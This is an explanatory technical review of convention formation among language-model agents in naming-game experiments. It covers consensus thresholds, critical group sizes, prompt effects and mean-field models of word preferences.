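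Individual agents behave quite differently from those in the minimal game. Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 chooses between Q and M after each possible short history. After one match, it repeats the successful word 99.4% of the time, much as an agent in the minimal game would. But after one mismatch, it switches to its partner's word 97.3% of the time.

When a Llama 3.1 agent first succeeds with M and then fails because its partner chose Q, it switches to Q 84% of the time. In the minimal game it would switch 25% of the time, because it would add Q only if it were the hearer, which happens half the time, and would then choose Q half the time.

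If agents always repeated a word after a match and switched after a mismatch, the population would never reach consensus. When an M user meets a Q user, both switch, so there is still one user of each word. A population that started with 12 users of each word would always have 12 of each. Agreement therefore depends on how agents use their earlier interactions as well as their latest one.

A longer history can help by amplifying a lead. Suppose 60% of the population uses M. An agent that copies its latest partner will choose M 60% of the time, so the lead doesn't grow. An agent that copies the majority of its last five partners will choose M about 68% of the time. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), a study of populations that mix models from seven families, found that language models tend to choose the word that fills most of their memory, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models.

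### How neutral agents come to favour a word

In the minimal game, equally good words are equally likely to win. But among the language models, some letters won far more often than others, and the most successful letters differed between models. The lists were shuffled, so the order in which the letters were listed cannot explain this.

Some models were biased toward certain letters from the start. When Llama 3 agents with empty memories could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A, and their populations always agreed on it. But a bias also emerged when agents started out neutral, as the table shows for Q and M.

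| Model | Agents with empty memories choosing M | Runs won by M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50%. The evidence for a collective preference is strong for the three Llama models but weak for Claude. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

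Llama 3.1's responses show where the preference comes from. After two failures in which its partner picked the other letter each time, an agent chooses M next 55% of the time if it had chosen Q and then M, and 85% of the time if it had chosen M and then Q. If the model treated the letters alike, these two probabilities would add up to 100%. Averaged over the eight most likely histories at this stage, agents choose M 56% of the time. From then on they meet M more often in successful interactions, which reinforces the preference.

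This makes the winner hard to predict from a quick test of a single agent. After one interaction, Llama 3.1 agents lean very slightly towards Q on average, yet M wins every run. Predicting the winner requires knowing how the model responds to longer histories and how often each history occurs. Flint and colleagues later combined these in a mean-field theory.

The collective preference can also pull a population out of consensus, which never happens in the naming game. Flint Ashery and colleagues started Llama 3.1 populations with every agent's memory full of successful interactions on Q, but the populations soon switched to M. Populations of the other three models kept whichever letter they started with.

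### Whether the models already know the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections to calling these conventions spontaneous. The first is that the simulation code removes other words from an agent's inventory after a success, which would make repeating the successful word trivial.

That doesn't fit the published description of the language-model game, where a match deletes nothing from memory. The histories that Flint Ashery and colleagues tabulate include a mismatch followed by a match, so the mismatch stays in memory. The minimal game, which they simulated for comparison, does delete words after a match. Confusingly, they reply to the objection by defending the deletion rule as a standard part of the naming game, without mentioning this difference.

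The second, more serious objection is that language models have probably read about coordination games during training, so they may be reproducing known results. Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules of the game and asked each one ten times whether the set-up resembled an existing theory, what to do after a success, and how the game would end for the whole population. Most models recognised a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. Many also predicted that everyone would converge, but less reliably.

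The original team, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They noticed that the models' answers about "global" convergence described two players settling on one choice. They then asked eight models, five times each, whether they faced a single player or a whole population, and every model answered "a single player" each time.

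Ashery and colleagues argue that this advice would prevent consensus if agents followed it strictly, because different pairs would succeed with different words and then never change. Their argument extends even to the more flexible rule of repeating after a match and switching after a mismatch, which leaves the number of users of each word unchanged. They also point out that recognising the game can't explain why M beats Q, why Llama 3.1 abandons a successful convention, or why a small committed minority can overturn one.

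Barrie and Törnberg show that the models recognise the type of game, which weakens any claim that the experiment shows how conventions would arise among people who had never heard of such games. It weakens predictions about AI agents much less. A model that repeats successful words because it has read game theory still repeats them, and researchers can measure how often. The reply shows that recognition alone doesn't determine the winning word. Neither side tested whether the agents would agree as easily if they didn't recognise the game.

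Language-model agents paired at random might not reach consensus. Agents that must agree on a file format while doing other work may not see their task as a coordination game, and so may be less inclined to repeat what worked. In this kind of research, models often recognize what is being studied. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 social simulations with language models, showed six recent models the studies' instructions. The models identified the purpose in 65% of cases, according to the September 2026 version. Older models identified it in 51% of cases in a pilot, though on a smaller set of papers.

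Flint Ashery and colleagues had a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, choose between two random strings of characters. After a match, it repeated one string 47% of the time and the other 69%, whereas the tuned model nearly always repeated its letter. Both versions had learned from the same initial body of text, so training on text about coordination games wasn't enough to produce the strong tendency to repeat successes. The comparison is imperfect because the tuned model chose between letters rather than strings.

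Bin Tareaf (2026) found in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* that a shared preference for certain names can also make agreement easy. The study used the same basic design, with 24 agents, ten names and a memory window of five, but at first gave every agent the names in the same order. When each agent got its own order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth.

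Bin Tareaf concluded that the agents had originally agreed because they shared a preference, and that negotiation became important only when the new list orders disrupted that preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already guarded against the effect of list order, and their populations also agreed on pairs of words that showed no initial preference. In their ten-letter game, though, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 initially favoured some letters. In Bin Tareaf's study, one model stopped forming conventions after a seemingly irrelevant change to the prompt, when a table replaced the sentence describing its persona. Forecasts based on a policy measured with one prompt may therefore be poor for another.

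### One partner for 100 rounds

The prompt presents every partner as the same Player 2 in a 100-round game, which could affect how a model uses its history.

Suppose an agent's last five partners chose M, M, M, M and Q, in that order. If all five were the same agent, the final Q might mean that this partner had switched, and it would be reasonable to switch to Q as well. If they were five random members of a population, only one of the five would have chosen Q, and M would still be the better guess.

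Llama 3.1 tends to switch words after one success and one failure, which fits the single-partner reading. With M from one partner and Q from another in memory, a model that only counted past partners' choices would favour neither, but Llama 3.1 strongly favours the more recent one. It could also be giving more weight to recent text, whether or not it treats its partners as one. Either way, following the latest partner doesn't enlarge a word's lead, so the wording may slow consensus.

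Flint Ashery and colleagues tested two other prompts with Llama 3, one written as a narrative and one as bullet points. Both led to consensus, but they still described a game between two players, so these results don't show how much the fixed partner matters. The researchers also noticed that agents sometimes accepted a loss to hurt the other player's score, as if Player 2 were an opponent. A direct test would keep the models, letters and random pairing the same and tell only some populations that their partners change.

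Ashery and colleagues note that several human participants in Centola and Baronchelli's 2015 experiment guessed partway through that they were no longer playing with the same person.

### When every agent sees the whole population

Some experiments have found a limit on how many language-model agents can agree, but under very different conditions. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) describes a simulation in which half the agents started with one opinion and half with another, each labelled with a meaningless letter. At each step, the program picked one agent, showed it a list of everyone else's current opinions and prompted it to choose one to support. The agents had no memory, earned no points and were not told to agree. The program swapped the labels at random to cancel any preference for a letter.

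With 50 agents and about ten updates each, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

Nine of the ten models followed the same formula closely; GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception. Let m be the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B. The chance that an agent chooses A is

1 / (1 + e^(−2gm))

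where g is the majority force, a measure of how strongly the model follows the majority. If 60% of agents support A, then m is 0.2. An agent with g = 0.5 chooses A 55% of the time, so the majority shrinks. With g = 1 it chooses A about 60% of the time, and with g = 2 about 69%, so the majority grows.

A majority force g above 1 is enough for a lasting majority, but unanimity requires a stronger force. Even when all the others support A, an agent chooses B with a probability of about e^(−2g), so in a group of N agents, about N × e^(−2g) dissent at any time. This number falls to one when g is half the natural logarithm of N, which is the threshold De Marzo and colleagues derive for full agreement. The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

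Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but in most models the force weakened as the list of agents got longer. This results in a critical group size of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still above the required threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The time to full agreement grows logarithmically with group size below the critical size and exponentially above it, so a large group above it would in practice never become unanimous.

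A group that fails this test may still be close to consensus. With 1,000 agents and a majority force of 2, the formula predicts that about 98% will support the same opinion at any time. It also predicts that individual agents keep switching opinions, so the remaining 2% are not always the same agents. By contrast, a University of Konstanz press release, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, describes groups above the limit as splitting into two factions that each stick to their decision. De Marzo and colleagues did show a group of 150 agents breaking into smaller ones, but they had programmed the simulation to separate agents with different opinions whenever a group failed to agree in time.

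The formula also held in a test where models preferred one opinion to the other. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added a term for the model's own preference and measured both parameters for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. They then started populations with 95% of agents on the side the model disliked. The measurements correctly predicted which populations stayed there and which returned to the preferred side. A theory based on individual responses can therefore predict a collective outcome, at least when every agent sees the same list.

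De Marzo suggested to Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that giving agents a goal might make agreement easier, but a goal doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents that could all communicate with one another to settle on one number. Agreement was unreliable even when no agent was faulty or malicious, and became less reliable in larger groups. Most failures came from timeouts and stalled discussions.

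These size limits don't carry over to the pairwise game. When agents see everyone's opinion, the prompt gets longer with every added agent and the model's response can change. In the pairwise game, an agent with a full memory reads five past interactions whether the population has 24 members or 200, and nothing in the prompt indicates the population's size.

Llama 3 70B was tested in both kinds of experiment. Its critical size was about 30 when each agent saw all the others, yet 200 of its agents reached consensus when they met in pairs. The comparison isn't controlled, because the paired agents earned points for matching and could rely on a preference for certain letters. Still, it shows that a model has no single maximum group size for agreement. If large paired populations stay divided, as Llama 3.1 agents did over "more" and "less", it can't be because each agent has a longer list to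 read.

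## When agents agree but do not settle: the threshold between consensus and fragmentation

A population can fail to reach consensus even under random pairing if agents who agree on one word keep their others. In 2007 Baronchelli and colleagues tested how much indecision would prevent consensus by varying the commitment probability β, the chance that two agents drop their other words after agreeing on one. Otherwise, both keep all their words. Failed interactions work as in the minimal naming game.

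Agents can ignore almost two thirds of their successes and still reach consensus. If they ignore more than that, two words remain in use.

### Why the threshold is one third

A population approaching consensus usually has only two words left, so the two-word game is enough to find the threshold. Each agent holds only A, only B, or both. The lead of A is the number of agents with only A minus the number with only B.

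Some meetings don't, on average, change one word's lead over the other. When an agent with only A meets one with only B, the hearer ends up with both words, and the two agents are equally likely to be the hearer. When two agents with both words meet, they are as likely to agree on B as on A.

That leaves meetings between an agent with one word and an agent with both. If the first agent holds only A, the possibilities are:

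| What happens | How often | Effect on the lead of A |
|---|---|---|
| The agent with both words hears A | 1/2 | +1 with probability β |
| The agent with both words says A | 1/4 | +1 with probability β |
| The agent with both words says B | 1/4 | −1, because the other agent adds B |

Three quarters of these meetings help A, but only if the agents commit. The remaining quarter always hurts A. The average change is therefore 3β/4 − 1/4, which is positive when β is above 1/3. The same calculation applies to B when the first agent holds only B. The leading word has more of these meetings, so its lead grows when β is above this threshold.

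As before, let a, b and m be the shares of agents with only A, only B and both. Mean-field theory then gives the change in a per population round as

−ab + βm² + ((3β − 1)/2)am

and the equation for b has a and b swapped. Subtracting one from the other shows that the lead, a − b, changes at the rate

((3β − 1)/2) × m(a − b)

When β = 1, these equations describe the ordinary two-word game. When β is below 1/3, the rate has the opposite sign to the lead, so the leading word loses ground until the two are equally common.

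The next table applies the equations to a population close to an even split.

| β | A small lead | Agents holding both words at an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | grows 2.7-fold every 4 population rounds | 24% |
| 0.5 | grows 2.7-fold every 11 | 37% |
| 0.35 | grows 2.7-fold every 88 | 45% |
| 0.3 | shrinks 2.7-fold every 41 | 49% |
| 0.2 | shrinks 2.7-fold every 9 | 58% |

(The formula that Baronchelli and colleagues print for the even split has 17β² where their own equations give 9β². At β = 1 it produces the mistaken 18% that also appears in the 2008 paper.)

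The outcome changes abruptly at the threshold, β = 1/3. At β = 0.35 a large population ends with everyone using one word, and at β = 0.3 it ends with the two words equally common. No value of β produces a stable majority of, say, 80%. A forecast based on a measured β is therefore reliable well away from the threshold but can be completely wrong close to it.

Below the threshold, a population stays in consensus if every agent holds only A, but a population near consensus is unstable. If a few agents in a large population still hold B alongside A, B will usually spread until it is as common as A.

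The even split is active coexistence. Speakers say each word half the time, and each agent is the hearer about once per population round, so an agent with only A picks up B after two population rounds on average, whatever the value of β. The shares stay steady only because other agents drop words at the same rate.

### How long a small population stays divided

In a finite population of N agents, chance eventually produces consensus even below the threshold. Blythe (2008), in *Generic modes of consensus formation in stochastic language dynamics*, calculated how long this takes in a family of two-word models that includes both the naming game and the voter model. Consensus takes on the order of N ln N interactions when the average change favours the more common word, N² when it favours neither word, and a number that grows exponentially with N when it favours the less common word.

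Blythe showed that the average behaviour of the β model follows the same equations as this family, although the model doesn't belong to it. His formula for the exponential case is less certain than the general pattern. Waiting times in simulations were consistent with exponential growth, but some were shorter than the formula predicts, and he could not run populations large enough to confirm it.

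Populations just above the threshold also reach consensus slowly. In the two-word game, Baronchelli and colleagues found that the time to consensus is inversely proportional to the distance from 1/3, so halving the distance doubles the time. If agents can invent any number of words, the threshold appears to be the same, but halving the distance multiplies the time by only about 1.2.

A run that ends without consensus could therefore come from either side of the threshold.

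### More words, different rules and networks

The threshold at 1/3 is the highest of a series. As β falls further, the population passes a threshold below which three words can survive, then one for four, and so on. In simulations that started with empty inventories, the number of surviving words grew exponentially as β fell further below 1/3. Baronchelli and colleagues located these lower thresholds only by simulation, because each possible inventory needs its own equation and ten words allow 1,023 inventories.

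The value of 1/3 also depends on which agents drop their words. In *Role of feedback and broadcasting in the naming game*, Baronchelli (2010) considered versions in which only one partner does so. The table of meetings above gives the new thresholds directly:

- If only the hearer drops words, A gains only when the agent with both words hears it. The average change is β/2 − 1/4, and the threshold rises to 1/2.
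- If only the speaker drops words, A gains only when the agent with both words says it. The average change is β/4 − 1/4, and the threshold is 1.

When only speakers drop words, a population can never be on the consensus side of the threshold, because β can't exceed 1. Even when agents are fully committed (β = 1), the population is exactly at the threshold and reaches agreement only through random fluctuations. In Baronchelli's simulations, the time to consensus in this case grew roughly as N², compared with N^1.5 when both partners or only the hearer dropped words.

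The AB model, a closely related model of competition between two languages in which some agents are bilingual, has no such threshold. *Consensus and ordering in language dynamics* (Castelló, Baronchelli and Loreto, 2009) compares it with the two-word naming game. At β = 1 the two models have the same mean-field equations, apart from a difference in speed. But in the AB model, bilingual agents have no influence on agents who speak one language. It therefore has no counterpart to the last row of the table, the only one that works against the leading word. Any β above zero leads to consensus, though slowly when β is low.

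Two models can produce the same curve when agents are decisive but give opposite forecasts when agents hesitate. The success curves that Flint Ashery and colleagues matched to the naming game therefore can't show whether their agents have a threshold at 1/3.

On networks, the threshold depends on how the program chooses pairs. If it picks a random link and then decides which end speaks, the threshold stays at 1/3 even when some agents have far more links than others. Agents with many links have more weight in the equations, but the factor 3β − 1 is unchanged. If the program instead picks a random agent and then one of its neighbours, well-connected agents are more likely to be the neighbour, so they mostly play that role. The threshold then falls below 1/3, whether the first agent or the neighbour speaks, so agents that are less committed can still reach consensus. It falls further when links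 are distributed more unequally.

These network results come from equations that treat neighbours as independent, and Baronchelli and colleagues checked them with simulations on randomly built networks. A square grid is a harder test because neighbours share most of their history. Brigatti and Hernández (2016), in *Finite size scaling analysis of a nonequilibrium phase transition*, simulated grids of 400 to 3,600 agents for 40 billion interactions per run. They estimated a threshold of 0.329 for an infinitely large grid, close to 1/3.

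The switch came at a lower β in smaller grids, near 0.30 with 900 agents, so a small population can reach consensus at values of β that would keep a large one divided. However, these runs were extremely long, at 40 billion interactions, or about 44 million population rounds for 900 agents.

### A language model as the listener

In the β model, the researcher chooses the commitment probability. De Nobili and colleagues instead measured how often language models commit when answering yes or no for the listener. In their game, a yes always makes both agents keep only the speaker's word, and a no makes the listener add that word if it is new.

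A listener can therefore make two kinds of error. It can say no to a word it already holds, in which case nothing changes, as in the β model when agents fail to commit. It can also say yes to a word it doesn't hold, and then it throws away its whole inventory for a word it has just met. Two acceptance rates describe this behaviour:

- π is the chance that the listener says yes to a word it already holds.
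- φ is the chance that the listener says yes to a word it does not hold.

The β model is the special case in which π = β and φ = 0. To find the threshold for other values of φ, take the same meeting as before, between an agent with only A and an agent with both words. Three quarters of the time the word spoken is A, which the listener holds, and a yes adds one to the lead of A. In the remaining quarter, the agent with only A hears B. If it says no, it adds B and the lead falls by one. If it says yes, both agents end up with only B and the lead falls by three. The average change is

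3π/4 − (1 − φ)/4 − 3φ/4 = (3π − 2φ − 1)/4

The population therefore moves towards consensus when

3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

De Nobili and colleagues derive this condition from mean-field equations. Its left-hand side, which can be called the ordering value, measures how strongly the population favours the leading word. Accepting unknown words makes consensus harder, so the required π rises from 1/3 when φ = 0 to 2/3 when φ = 0.5.

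The condition gives the right answer in two familiar cases. In the minimal naming game, π = 1 and φ = 0, so the ordering value is 2, the highest possible. In the voter model, the listener accepts every word, so π = φ = 1 and the ordering value is 0. This fits what Castellano and colleagues report, that the voter model has no drift under random pairing.

De Nobili and colleagues also use a simpler measure of order: the share of interactions in which listeners accept a known word minus the share in which they accept an unknown one. This measure cannot detect the threshold because it leaves out the rival words that listeners add after saying no. With φ = 0, it is therefore positive for any π above zero, including values at which a large population would stay divided.

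### Three kinds of listener

The researchers used three open models that they could run on their own machines: Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Mistral AI's Mistral with 7 billion and Microsoft's phi3 with 14 billion. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, over 11 values from 0.05 to 2. Populations had 50 to 150 agents, and agents with empty inventories drew their first word from a pool of 10,000 English words. The researchers ran each setting 10 to 15 times, with up to 100,000 interactions per run, or 175,000 for phi3.

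The table gives the acceptance rates with 150 agents. The π values are the levels at which the rate settled, and the last column gives the fitted scaling exponent for the time to consensus.

| Model | π, from lowest to highest temperature | φ | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 1.0 to 0.55 | up to 0.5 early in the hottest runs, then falling | 1.61 ± 0.28 |
| Mistral | 1.0 throughout | below about 0.15 early on, then zero | 1.28 ± 0.13 |
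| phi3 | 0.75 to 0.30 | near zero; 0.03 to 0.05 at the highest temperature | 1.59 ± 0.47 |

At high temperatures, Llama often accepts words that aren't in its inventory, and its ordering value is about −0.35 early in the hottest runs. As the population becomes more orderly, φ falls, the ordering value turns positive, and the agents agree. The time to consensus increases about fourfold across the temperature range.

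Mistral behaves almost like the classical hearer, which simply looks the word up. Its ordering value stays near 2, and temperature has no measurable effect on how long agreement takes. For these two models, the ordering value correctly indicates how temperature affects the speed of consensus.

phi3 is a conservative listener that says no too often. Since φ is almost zero, it is the closest of the three to the β model, with π in the role of β. Its π also passes through 1/3 as the temperature rises, which makes it the best test of the threshold.

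The scaling exponents come from too narrow a range of population sizes to test the theory well. Mistral's listeners are nearly classical, so its exponent should be close to 1.5 under the 3/2 law, but the fitted value is 1.28. Llama's exponent rises from about 1.3 at low temperatures to 2.0 at the highest. A population at the threshold would have an exponent of 2, but Llama's value could also be a temporary effect of small populations.

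### Testing the threshold on phi3

At its lowest temperature, phi3 has an ordering value of about +1.25 and should reach consensus easily. At its highest, the value is about −0.1, so two or more words should coexist. But with 150 agents, two or more words coexisted at the lowest temperature, and the agents reached consensus at the highest.

In the hottest runs, agents never held more than about four words on average, and within about 10,000 interactions, or 67 population rounds, they held about one each. They can't have been evenly split between two words, because about half of them would then have held both and the average would have been near 1.5. In the coldest runs, the average peaked at about 34 words per agent and was still about 30 at the end, while the number of different words levelled off at about seven.

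De Nobili and colleagues write that strict consensus "is always reached", even though they report that the coldest phi3 populations did not reach it during the simulation. Their plots of consensus times also mark settings in which at least one run did not finish. At most, the statement can mean that at every setting, some runs reached consensus.

The two averages for the coldest runs are also hard to reconcile, since an agent can't hold 30 different words if only seven exist. The averages may combine runs that agreed with runs that kept dozens of words, or the agents' word lists may contain repeats.

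#### Was the population too small?

The paper explains the hottest runs by noting that the threshold is sharp only in an infinitely large population, so 150 agents can reach consensus despite a slightly negative ordering value. That is true, but it doesn't explain how quickly they reached it. With 150 agents and an ordering value of −0.1, Blythe's formula gives a wait of roughly a million interactions, about a hundred times longer than the runs took. The formula is approximate, but the gap is large. Even a population exactly at the threshold would need on the order of N² interactions, which is 22,500 for 150 agents.

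The true ordering value is probably lower than −0.1, because the paper's figure treats φ as zero. With the paper's measured φ of 0.03 to 0.05, the value is closer to −0.2 and the expected wait is even longer, which makes the speed harder to explain.

Within the tested range, the formula also predicts that going from 50 to 150 agents at an ordering value of −0.1 should lengthen the time to consensus roughly a hundredfold. Phi3's average exponent across temperatures, 1.59, implies a sixfold increase. Fitting the hottest runs separately would test the formula better, without requiring larger populations.

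A more likely explanation is that a single π doesn't describe phi3's listeners. According to the paper, the measured rates change over time and average over inventories of different sizes. This matters because, once a population has nearly agreed, most listeners hold only one word and hear it again, so answering no changes nothing. If these cases dominate the measured π, we can learn little from it about listeners who still have a choice to make.

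Suppose φ is zero and listeners with one word say yes to it 30% of the time. Meetings between an agent with A and an agent with both words then favour A if listeners with two words say yes to a known word more than 35% of the time. A difference of just over five percentage points would therefore put the population on the consensus side of the threshold, but agreement as fast as phi3's would need a larger difference.

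#### Why the coldest population stalled

The paper's explanation for the lowest-temperature runs is inventory size. The ordering condition covers only two words, but these agents had accumulated dozens, so the paper argues that at a π of 0.75 they had a much larger vocabulary to narrow down.

The two-word theory doesn't cover large inventories, but a constant π of 0.75 couldn't sustain them. If each agent held 34 words, and all 75 or so words invented by 150 agents were still equally common, a listener would already hold the speaker's word about 45% of the time and accept it in three quarters of those cases. About a third of interactions would succeed, and each success would delete about 66 words. A failure adds at most one word, so the inventories would shrink quickly.

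phi3 must therefore have said yes to known words much less often when its list was long. The 0.75 may come mainly from runs, or stages of runs, in which lists were short. De Nobili and colleagues propose an extended theory that tracks inventory size, but it still uses one π for lists of every length, so it would have the same problem.

Across all population sizes, phi3's fitted consensus times rise by a factor of about 2.4 over the temperature range, although the fit is uncertain. With 150 agents, however, the populations at the lowest temperatures were the slowest to reach consensus. Runs that never reached consensus may have distorted the fit.

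#### What the prompt asks

A low π may also reflect the wording of the question. The prompt describes the model as an agent with its own language and vocabulary and requires a yes-or-no answer. It then lists the agent's words, followed by the question "Do we add w to the list?", where w is the speaker's word.

If the word is already on the list, a sensible answer is no, because it doesn't need to be added again, but the experiment counts that answer as a failure to recognise the word. If the word is new, a sensible answer might be yes, but in this game yes makes both agents discard all their other words, while no adds the new word to the list. A listener that took the question literally would have π = 0 and φ = 1, which gives the lowest possible ordering value, −3.

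None of the three models behaved that way consistently. Mistral accepted known words and rejected new ones, as the game intends. phi3 rejected almost all new words, so a literal reading can't explain all its answers. It seems to have a general tendency to answer no, and the wording gives it another reason to when the word is already listed.

De Nobili and colleagues recognise that the prompt's wording could shift both rates. They say a prompt could just as legitimately ask whether the proposed word is already in the list, but they did not have the computing budget to compare prompts. They also cite a related study of language models on grids, in which rewording the prompt changed the measured parameters but not the overall behaviour. This finding offers limited reassurance near a threshold, where raising π from 0.30 to 0.40 would change the forecast from coexistence to consensus.

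They propose that designers measure π and φ with a few test prompts before deploying a population of agents. But for phi3, a forecast based on the average rates would have been wrong at both ends of the temperature range. A fairer test would measure the rates separately for inventories of different lengths and use more than one prompt wording. Researchers could then simulate large populations from the resulting table of rates, as Flint and colleagues did with word choices, and check whether the predicted coexistence appears.

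## Word preferences and memory: why some large populations never settle

The argument for consensus assumes that agents treat all words alike. A fixed preference for one word doesn't prevent consensus, but a preference that changes with an agent's memory can prevent it.

To see why a fixed preference is harmless, consider a two-word naming game in which an agent that holds both words says A with probability p, whatever its history. Suppose one agent holds both words, all the others hold only B, and the first agent meets one of them. It is the speaker half the time, so with probability p/2 it says A and its partner adds A, leaving two agents with both words. Otherwise the two agree on B, and the first agent drops A.

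Even at p = 0.9, A spreads in 45% of these meetings and loses its only holder in 55%, so on average it dies out. As long as p is below 1, a large population that has agreed on B keeps it, however much the agents prefer A. The preference matters earlier in the game, when it helps A get ahead.

### Reading a model's policy

In their 2026 study of group size, Flint and colleagues measured how preferences change with memory in four models: Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a Qwen model. They used eleven word pairs, including "her" and "his", "old" and "young", and "less" and "more", from a benchmark for social stereotypes.

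For each model and word pair, they measured the policy for all 1,365 possible memories with a window of five, at a temperature of 0.5. A temperature below 1 makes the model choose its more likely word even more often. If it would choose one word 75% of the time at a temperature of 1, the odds are 3 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares those odds to 9 to 1, so the model chooses that word 90% of the time.

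With the resulting tables of probabilities, simulating populations of two to a million agents takes little compute. Quadir gives that range in an account of the study for City St George's, University of London.

Flint and colleagues checked the tables against text that the models generated. They gave Phi-4 each of the 64 full memories for a window of three, with "his" and "her" as the words, and collected 1,000 answers per memory. The answers differed significantly from the table for 4 of the 64 memories, and about three would be expected by chance. In all four cases, the model still favoured the same word as the table.

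They also ran live populations of Phi-4 on two word pairs and of Llama on "straight" and "gay", and each word won about as often as in the simulations. None of these checks involved the two pairs on which large Llama populations stay divided, so the evidence for that result comes from simulated agents with measured policies.

### How interaction changes a preference

With 24 agents and 1,000 runs for each model and pair, Flint and colleagues compared an agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, with the word on which the population agreed. They found three effects:

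- Interaction can amplify a preference. Llama agents lean towards "Mexican" over "American" at first, and their populations choose it more consistently than single agents do.
- It can create one. Llama and GPT-4o agents start out neutral between "White" and "African", but their populations favour "African". The study counts agents as neutral only if their first choices are within about one percentage point of an even split.
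- It can reverse one. Llama agents initially prefer "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more usually agree on "gay".

The naming game with a fixed preference produces only the first effect. Phi-4 comes closest to the game's predictions but still departs strongly from them in five of the eleven pairs.

Reversal can happen because an agent uses its empty-memory preference only once. Its later choices depend on the other 1,364 entries in the table, which can favor the other word. In a very small population, the first few choices can settle the outcome before those entries have much influence, which would explain why Llama's reversal occurs only with six or more agents.

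The later entries also differ between models. Agents of all four models make nearly the same first choices between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi-4 populations settle on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settle on "his".

Flint and colleagues also tried a richer game in which agents could give each other short reasons for their choices. Populations of neutral agents again developed a preference that grew stronger with population size. The researchers have not yet established whether reversal also occurs in this version.

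### Why large populations are more predictable

In every case, one word became more likely to win as the population grew. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. The size at which the winner became certain ranged from 2 agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

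The reason is that chance matters less in a large population. Random swings in a word's share shrink as the number of agents grows, while the pull from the agents' average preference stays the same. But the winner is certain only if the population reaches consensus.

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, derived a similar threshold from a simpler model. Each agent holds a probability for each word. A speaker draws a word from its own probabilities, and the listener moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that word. If a slight preference multiplies the odds of saying one of two words by e^h, that word wins with a probability of about

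1 / (1 + e^(−Nh/α))

Suppose α is 0.2 and the preference raises the odds by 1%, turning an even choice into 50.25% against 49.75%. The favoured word then wins about 60% of the time with 8 agents, 73% with 20 and more than 99% with 100. When Tanaka had GPT-4o agents choose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied between runs with 8 agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800.

Consensus time grows differently with population size in the two studies. Flint and colleagues found that the most common time to consensus grew with the logarithm of population size, as in the two-word naming game. In Tanaka's model without a word preference, the time grows in proportion to population size when measured in population rounds, and experiments with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed nearly the same growth.

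The likely explanation is that Tanaka's agents get no reward for matching. In that model, listeners drift towards what they hear, so a word's lead doesn't grow on average, whereas agents rewarded for matching can amplify it. Both studies used GPT-4o, so how consensus time grows depends on the game and the prompt as well as the model.

Flint and colleagues also found that in medium-sized populations, most runs ended quickly but a few stayed mixed for much longer, which the most common time doesn't show. As populations grew further, runs won by the weaker word took longer than those won by the stronger one, until the weaker word stopped winning. Beyond that size, the typical time to consensus levelled off. This levelling off makes sense if the preference gives the stronger word a lead that is a fixed share of the population, because the lead then doesn't have to grow from a small random difference.

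### An equation for the whole population

To explain these results, Flint and colleagues wrote a mean-field equation for the share of agents with each possible memory. Let x_k be the share of agents with memory k. It changes at the rate

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

where P_k(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term covers agents that lose memory k because a new interaction changes it. The double sum goes through every possible pair of memories and adds up the agents that arrive at memory k.

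The policy determines all the chances P_k(i, j). Let q(i) be the probability that an agent with memory i says word 1. An agent with memory i that meets one with memory j then adds one of four entries to its memory:

| Entry added | Probability |
|---|---|
| said 1, heard 1 | q(i) × q(j) |
| said 1, heard 2 | q(i) × (1 − q(j)) |
| said 2, heard 1 | (1 − q(i)) × q(j) |
| said 2, heard 2 | (1 − q(i)) × (1 − q(j)) |

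(The October 2025 preprint misprints the last probability; *Indirect tipping* gives it correctly.)

With a window of five, there are 1,365 linked equations, one for each possible memory. They contain no adjustable constants, so once the researchers have measured the policy, they can calculate what a very large population will do. Using the product x_i x_j requires the usual assumptions that agents are paired at random and that partners are independent of each other.

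In one unit of time in the equation, which is half a population round, each agent has one interaction on average. Passaro and colleagues multiply the right-hand side by 2 to measure time in population rounds.

### Testing whether consensus is stable

Suppose every agent remembers five matches on word 1. If agents with that memory always say word 1 again, the population stays in consensus. But if a few agents say word 2, each stray use leaves a mismatch in the memories of both the speaker and its partner. Those agents may then say word 2 themselves, which puts more mismatches into other agents' memories.

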